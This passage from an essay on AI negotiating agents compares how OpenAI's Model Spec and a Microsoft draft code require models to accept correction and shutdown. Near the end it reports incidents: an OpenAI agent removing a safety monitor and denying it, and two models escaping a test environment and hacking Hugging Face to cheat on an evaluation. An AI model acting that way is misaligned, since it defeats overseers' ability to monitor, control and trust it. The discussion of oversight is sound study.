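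Freezing a model's weights, which Garrido-Merchán treats as the nearest machine equivalent of a promise, would make an agent more credible but also stop anyone from correcting it. It is safer to put the commitment outside the agent, such as in a deposit that the buyer forfeits by paying more than $16,000, much like Schelling's bet. The buyer can still stop or correct the agent at any time, and loses the deposit only by conceding.

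### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask of their models

AI companies have begun to write down who may override their models. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, last revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A supplier bargaining with an agent built on GPT therefore has to consider three parties that could change what the agent does.

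日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a separate principle on oversight in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and must obey an instruction to pause or abandon a task. They may not directly or indirectly hide relevant information, evade monitoring or undermine human control over future models. A model that disagrees should raise its concerns through legitimate channels. OpenAI put the principle at the "root" level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The August version already barred models from aiming to avoid shutdown, but had no section on cooperating with it.

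OpenAI's Spec describes a model's judgement as fallible even when the model is confident, and does not let that judgement take priority over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for the model. Obedience therefore does not depend on the kind of calculation in the off-switch game. A model that puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.9 still has to stop when told to, even though it expects stopping to give a slightly worse result. This seems sensible, because the loss from carrying on can be much larger if the model is overconfident.

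An agent can accept stop orders without asking permission for everything. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. The change makes a mistake more likely and the payment may be hard to recover, so asking is worth the interruption.

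Cases that nobody's instructions cover are harder. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, asks models to use judgement in these cases while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the Spec warns against following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in situations its users did not foresee. It also warns against privately deciding what people "really" want, which replaces their judgement with the model's. The model can point out a consequence the user may have missed, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

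日本時事新聞 describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little, because ordering the cake straight away would ignore the earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight. The earlier request justifies a pause but does not bind the user.

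That example has a clear answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples do too, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to a level that users can override, though he reports that the AI model Claude Opus saw no practical difference.

OpenAI had explained its general position earlier, in *our approach to the model spec*. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for many people. The drawback of OpenAI's position is that a model will sometimes follow an instruction that others think is wrong.

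Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", and that systems should stay under human control rather than act on their own. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

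Microsoft and OpenAI agree about shutdown but differ in emphasis on what a model should do when it can't see how to finish a job within its instructions. Microsoft stresses that failure is acceptable, while OpenAI puts more weight on working out what the person wanted and checking with them. If an agent stops too readily, it wastes time, but the person at least knows that the work isn't done. An agent that relies on its own judgement is more useful, but it may guess wrong about something that can't be undone.

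Neither document is yet a reliable guide to what models do. Microsoft's draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec but acknowledges that they "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before revising the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Hürriyet Daily News also reports that in July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a code-sharing platform, to cheat on a security evaluation.

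If models followed these rules, no company could use them to build a negotiator that refuses to be stopped. A company could still make its offers binding through a contract or a deposit. The Spec's honesty requirement also seems to rule out a simpler method, in which the agent tells the other side that its limit is final even though its owner could raise it with a message.
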